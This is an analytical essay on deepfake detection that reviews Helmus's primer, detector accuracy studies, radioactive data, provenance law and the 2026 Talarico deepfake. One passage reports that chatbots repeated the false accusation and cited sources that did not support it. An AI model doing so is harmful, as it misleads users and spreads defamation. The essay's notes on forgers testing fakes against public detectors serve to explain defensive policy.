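| Video | 78% | 77% | 0.79 |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 0.93 |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 0.90 |

The audio result probably overstates the detectors' accuracy, because the test partly compares commercial detectors with one another. When the labelers could not trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

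The image detector's strength was that 99 percent of the images it flagged were fake, though it missed 29 percent of the fakes. A journalist could take a flag seriously but would learn less from the absence of one. About 63 percent of the test images were fake, so these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1 percent of the real ones. On a platform with 100 fakes among 100,000 files, as in the earlier example, it would catch 71 fakes and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

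In 2023, Helmus doubted that detectors could still match the 65 percent accuracy from Facebook's competition. He was right about free detectors used as their developers released them. The best commercial video detector reached 78 percent, on clips that people had found hard to judge. The two test sets differ too much to show whether detectors improved between 2020 and 2024, but the commercial detector's result doesn't support his guess that the best ones had become worse.

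Chandra and colleagues conclude that commercial detectors are still less accurate than human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90 percent or more. They inferred that figure without testing any analysts. The leader of their labeling team rechecked a tenth of the files and found disagreement on 6.6 to 9 percent of them. This shows that the labelers were fairly consistent, but they could still have been wrong. The team also removed the files it could not settle, and its labelers could search the web for the original footage, while the detectors had only the file. The comparison shows the value of looking beyond the file, but it does not establish that people are better than software at judging the file alone.

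Some of the failures are easy to reduce. When the team retrained the open-source models on 60 percent of the new data and tested them on the rest, the best video model rose to 75 percent accuracy and the best audio model to 86 percent, each within three points of the best commercial product. Before retraining, two of the video models were 21 percent less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other clips, and retraining cut that gap to 5 percent. Old training data had caused much of the error, so these detectors had not yet reached the mathematical limit that Helmus cites.

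Retraining helped less with fakes that the detectors were not designed to catch. Most video detectors are designed for fakes that cover the whole clip and affect the face. When only some of the faces in a video were fake, accuracy was 31 percent lower before retraining and 17 percent lower after it. When the fake altered an object, a place or a body, the gap widened from 17 percent to 35 percent after retraining. In audio, background music, which anyone can add without knowing how the detector works, lowered the retrained models' accuracy by 18 percent and made them miss many more fakes.

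More recent evidence supports this. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026), which presents a new detection system, reviews several other tests. In one, leading detectors' accuracy fell toward chance on AI images that had fooled people. In another, simple changes to a file's quality defeated most open-source detectors. The paper also cites audits that found commercial tools did worse on real political deepfakes than in the laboratory.

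Detectors still often score high when the test data resemble the training data. The winners of the image track in a 2024 contest with more than 2,200 participants reached 97 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake competition results announced emphasizing ethical technology use*. Such a score is useful to an organization that expects familiar fakes in good quality, but a newsroom that receives a compressed copy of a clip from an unknown generator should expect a much lower one.

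### Chatbots as detectors

Many people who doubt a picture will probably ask a chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested how well that works in a study from February to August 2026. Ahmed (2026), who helped run the test, describes it in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The team used AI tools to make false election content, including a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a memo on what looked like federal letterhead, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

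The same chatbots did well with text. All six that the team tested declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. A chatbot can check a claim about voting machines against a great deal of published information, but there may be nothing published about a new picture.

Every file in the detection part of the study was fake, so the study could not measure how often chatbots call a genuine photograph fake, an error that could do as much damage in an election as a missed fake. General chatbots are also a poor guide to how well specialist detectors work, because specialist detectors are trained for this one task.

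A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026 requires large AI companies to offer the public a free tool for detecting synthetic media. The Brennan Center repeated its test after that date, and the chatbots still failed. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies that the law covers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Compliance Week's account of the investigation, several platforms did not yet have a detection tool.

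## What role does Helmus give detection, and how have his proposals held up?

Although Helmus thinks detection is losing, he wants the U.S. government, researchers and social media platforms to keep investing in it. In the primer, he proposes a shared "deepfake zoo" of known fakes, "radioactive" training data that would mark the output of any generator trained on it, more research on labels, and possible limits on who may use the best detectors. Most of these ideas came from other people, chiefly Hwang. Helmus gives no budget or timetable for them.

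### The deepfake zoo

Detectors learn from examples, so their developers need a steady supply of recent fakes. Hwang proposed that platforms, researchers and companies collect synthetic media as it appears online and make the collection freely available. Helmus adds that platforms could open their own large stores of images to developers. He cites a database of deepfakes that Google released in 2019 as an early example.

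Chandra and colleagues improved free detectors by retraining them on recent fakes, which supports the idea. Their data set, Deepfake-Eval-2024, is close to what Hwang had in mind, since it consists of files that people had come across online. But it covers a single year, and TrueMedia.org, which supplied much of the material, shut down in January 2025. Other collections exist, but no known shared zoo continually takes in new fakes of every kind.

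An open zoo of everything found online would also spread deepfake pornography further, a problem Helmus does not discuss. Its operators would have to leave those videos out or restrict access. And a zoo has no samples from a generator that an adversary is holding back.

### Radioactive data

Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory introduced radioactive data in 2020 to find out whether someone had used a particular set of images to train a model, a purpose unrelated to deepfakes.

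They started with a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which summarize what is in the picture. In one common network they used, the list has 512 entries, so each image corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. For each category of image, such as goldfish, they picked a random direction u in that space. They then moved the features of some goldfish pictures along u by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

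A classifier that trains on these pictures learns its own direction w for goldfish, and it labels a picture "goldfish" if the features point strongly enough that way. Since the marked goldfish all lean toward u, w ends up leaning toward u too. To test a suspect classifier, the owner of the pictures calculates the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖).

If the classifier never saw the marked pictures, u is simply a random direction relative to w. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is nearly always close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044. A cosine of 0.01 for goldfish alone would therefore mean nothing. But the researchers worked with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and combined the evidence from all of them. An average cosine of 0.01 across 1,000 categories is about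 seven standard errors above zero. (A classifier that learns from scratch develops its own features, so the researchers first had to estimate a conversion between its feature space and theirs.)

They could detect the mark even when only 1 percent of the training images carried it. The probability that an unmarked classifier would produce a signal that strong was below one in 10,000.

Helmus reports this result correctly, but the models in these experiments classify pictures rather than generate them. The mark is in the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To find it, a tester needs either those weights or the ability to query the model and compare its errors on marked and unmarked pictures. A platform that receives a deepfake has only the file, without the weights or access to the model.

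The step from classifiers to deepfakes depends on a different paper, published in 2021 by Ning Yu and colleagues. They trained one network to hide a string of bits in a photograph and another to read it back. They then hid a string in a set of training photographs, trained GANs on the set, and found that the reading network could recover the string from the GANs' new pictures with very few errors. This is much closer to what Helmus needs, because the mark appears in the generated pictures. But he writes that these fingerprints "appear in deepfake video content," and Yu and colleagues worked with still images. The 1 percent figure also does not apply to their method, because it comes from a different kind of mark in a different kind of model.

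Helmus wants the government and industry to "proliferate" radioactive video data. As of late 2026, no government or large company is known to have done so. Huge numbers of unmarked pictures and videos were already online when he made the proposal, and a careful forger can avoid any public data set known to carry marks. Hwang expected sophisticated actors to avoid such data sets, but he saw a benefit in forcing them to gather their own data.

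Helmus also passes on a suggestion from Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, that videographers could "pollute" footage of prominent politicians so that any deepfake trained on it would be obvious to detectors. That made sense when a face swap required training on thousands of pictures of its target. A tool that animates a single user-supplied photograph does not train on the target's footage, so the pollution never enters the model.

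### Who should have the best detectors?

Two of Helmus's recommendations conflict over public access to government-funded detectors. In his second, he suggests that the government might limit public access to the detectors it pays for and hold them in "a kind of strategic reserve" for deepfakes that threaten national security. In his fourth, he writes that journalists, civic groups and other nontechnical people need high-quality detectors, that they should be easily accessible in the United States and abroad, and that the government should help fund them.

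The argument for restricting access to detectors comes from Claire Leibowicz, Jonathan Stray and Emily Saltz of the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, news media and nonprofits. By Helmus's account, they concluded in 2020 that adversaries would quickly use any public detector to build undetectable deepfakes. A forger can make many versions of a fake, test each one and publish one that passes. If the detector catches 90 percent of versions and each attempt is independent, a forger who makes 22 versions has about a 90 percent chance that at least one escapes. Forgers can do better by adjusting the fake after each result. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz wanted a process involving many parties to decide who gets access.

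There are also good arguments for keeping detectors open. Helmus points out that small and midsize news organizations depend on free tools, and they would probably be the last to get into a restricted program. Restriction also makes a detector harder to test. Outside researchers discovered how badly free detectors do on real-world deepfakes because they could run them. If a detector were secret, the public would have to trust the government that it works, which would be hard to do if the government used it to declare a damaging video of its own president fake.

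Helmus could reconcile his two recommendations by letting journalists send files to analysts who run the detector for them, though he does not propose this. The analysts could limit how many files each person submits, which would slow trial and error. His alternative to the reserve is broad deliberation among government and private stakeholders, which he admits would be difficult to coordinate.

The trend has mostly been toward openness. DARPA has published a catalog of SemaFor tools rather than holding them in reserve, though the government could be keeping other detectors secret.

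### Labels, provenance and watermarks

Helmus wants researchers to study where labels on fake content should appear, how prominent they should be and who should issue them. He cites Nathan Walter and colleagues' review of 24 attempts to correct health misinformation on social media, which found that corrections can work. But he has little evidence on deepfake labels. Labels based on a detector's results also make its mistakes public, and where fakes are rare, even a detector that is right 99 percent of the time would put most of its labels on genuine videos.

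Helmus does not rank his five recommendations, but he seems to expect detection to matter less over time. He writes that as credible deepfakes become cheap, media literacy programs "might need to sow mistrust" in video without provenance and promote trust in video that has it. Viewers would then rely more on a file's documented history than on a detector's result. He accepts that people would lose some trust in video and thinks this may be a necessary part of media literacy. This is in tension with his own warning about the "liar's dividend," the advantage that deepfakes give to people who dismiss genuine recordings as fake. According to the organizers' summary of his November 2022 talk, Helmus again worried that people can now question images and videos that once served as strong evidence.

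Whether distrust is reasonable depends on how many genuine videos carry provenance. Call that share a, and suppose that fakes never carry it. Learning that a video has no provenance then multiplies the odds that it is fake by

1 / (1 − a).

If 10 percent of genuine videos have provenance, its absence raises the odds that a video is fake by a factor of only 1.1. If 90 percent have it, the odds rise tenfold. Even then, on a platform where one video in 1,000 is fake, only about 1 percent of the videos without provenance would be fake. A viewer who distrusted all of them would usually be wrong, often about people who filmed on an old phone or had good reason to hide where they were. If a clip already had a 50 percent chance of being fake, the same tenfold rise in odds would bring the chance to 91 percent. Helmus's advice therefore works better for suspicious clips than as a general habit, and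 it works only once most cameras and platforms support provenance.

Helmus himself writes that provenance is "not a panacea." Adoption is limited, and the provenance record is usually stored as metadata, which many platforms strip when a user uploads a file. A watermark, a hidden signal that a generator adds to the pixels or sound, survives uploading better, but a determined forger can damage it or use a generator that does not add one.

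Microsoft compared these methods in a February 2026 report on media authentication. It concluded that no single method is enough and favored pairing a signed provenance record with a watermark, so that software can recover the record if someone strips it. Microsoft's researchers also warned that attackers could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine picture so that platforms label it as AI-made.

California's AI Transparency Act requires such marks, as well as the free detection tools described earlier. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the legislature postponed it to August. The act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. Each company's detection tool only has to check whether a file came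 from that company's own system.

These tools are much narrower than a general deepfake detector. Someone with a suspicious clip would have to guess which company's tool to try, and if every tool found nothing, the clip could still have come from a smaller company or a model the forger ran at home. The law also touches on the dispute over access, since it requires the tools to be public but lets a company reasonably limit access if there is a demonstrable risk to its system's security.

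### The Talarico video

Helmus follows Hwang in expecting that deepfakes "launched to major effect" would probably be detected. He argues that a good fake takes so much money, time and skill that investigators would probably catch whoever made it, and that the culprit could then face international pressure or sanctions. These reasons have little to do with detection software.

A case from the 2026 midterm elections tests this. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted two videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate, of sexually assaulting him in 2012. Talarico was teaching at a middle school in San Antonio at the time, and the account used the name of a real former pupil.

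Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) appeared the next day. The fact-checkers phoned the former pupil, who said that he was not the man in the video, which he called "very bad AI," and that Talarico had never behaved improperly toward him. They also ran both videos through a detector from the company Hive, which rated them 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated and also flagged the voice. They noticed that the lips did not quite match the words and that the body and background were unusually still. The blinking also looked artificial, a sign that Li and colleagues had written about eight years earlier and that could still help identify a fake.

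The phone call established more than the detector could, because only the former pupil could say that he had never made the accusation and that it was untrue. A high detector score suggests that a video is synthetic, but it doesn't show whether an accusation in the video is true, since people can lie in real videos and use AI to repeat true accusations.

Investigators also identified the likely source quickly. According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, concluded with high confidence on October 21 that the videos came from a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed. Ravitch (2026), in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, reposted a fact-check in which Clemson's Darren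 Linvill said the same group had used a paid actor from West Africa in 2024 to make a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Investigators can trace the accounts and recognize a reused story even when the actor is real.

Hwang and Helmus were right that people would expose a prominent fake, but it took about a day. The security company Alethea counted more than 850,000 views of the videos in the first 24 hours. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026), citing the New York Times, puts the total at close to a million. Some people may have watched more than once, and the counts do not show how many viewers believed the accusation. X had suspended the account by October 22, but other accounts had already shared the claim.

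Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot also repeated the false accusation when asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, blames a "data void," the period after a new claim appears when reliable outlets have not yet published anything about it. Someone has to publish a rebuttal to fill the void, so a detector's result helps only if a newsroom or platform acts on it.

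Other parts of Helmus's argument have held up less well. He thought the risk of getting caught would make adversaries hesitate, but Storm-1516 reused a plot that researchers had already linked to it. He also wrote that the need for thousands of training images would protect people who rarely appear on camera. But the former pupil thought someone had made the video from pictures and posts on his Facebook page. If so, a private person's social media account provided enough material. Helmus had expected these obstacles to fade, though, as they had in this case.

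The videos are also slight evidence against the Partnership on AI's prediction. A detector available to fact-checkers gave both videos scores above 99 percent, so whoever made them either did not test them against it or did not care about the result. The makers may not have needed to evade detection, since the videos drew nearly a million views.

### Brookings and Wilde

In 2019, three years before the primer, the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, published *Fighting Deepfakes When Detection Fails*, which plans for a time when detection no longer works. The paper still recommends continued funding for DARPA's MediFor program and grants to train journalists and fact-checkers to use detectors. It also recommends funding tools that might remain useful after detection fails, such as reverse video search and verification systems based on blockchains, which are shared ledgers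 that are hard to alter.

Helmus's program is similar to that of Brookings. Both call for better reverse video search, and Helmus relies on provenance where Brookings suggests blockchains. But Brookings wants to give journalists detectors and does not appear to share Helmus's interest in a reserve. Reverse video search can find the original of a slowed or face-swapped clip, but like reverse image search, it is weak when a model generates a video from scratch. Brookings feared that detection would stop working, but as of October 2026 that had not fully happened, at least for fakes as crude as the Talarico videos.

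Gavin Wilde, a researcher on information warfare and former National Security Council official, took a different view in 2025, favoring stronger institutions over technical fixes. The Talarico case mostly supports him, since the decisive steps were a phone call by fact-checkers and the work of researchers who had followed Storm-1516 for years. But the fact-checkers also used a detector, and software is faster than institutions. It can score a video within minutes of its posting, while the former pupil's denial came a day later. A platform could use a high score to slow the spread of a serious accusation until a person has checked it, which requires much less accuracy from the detector than a final verdict does.
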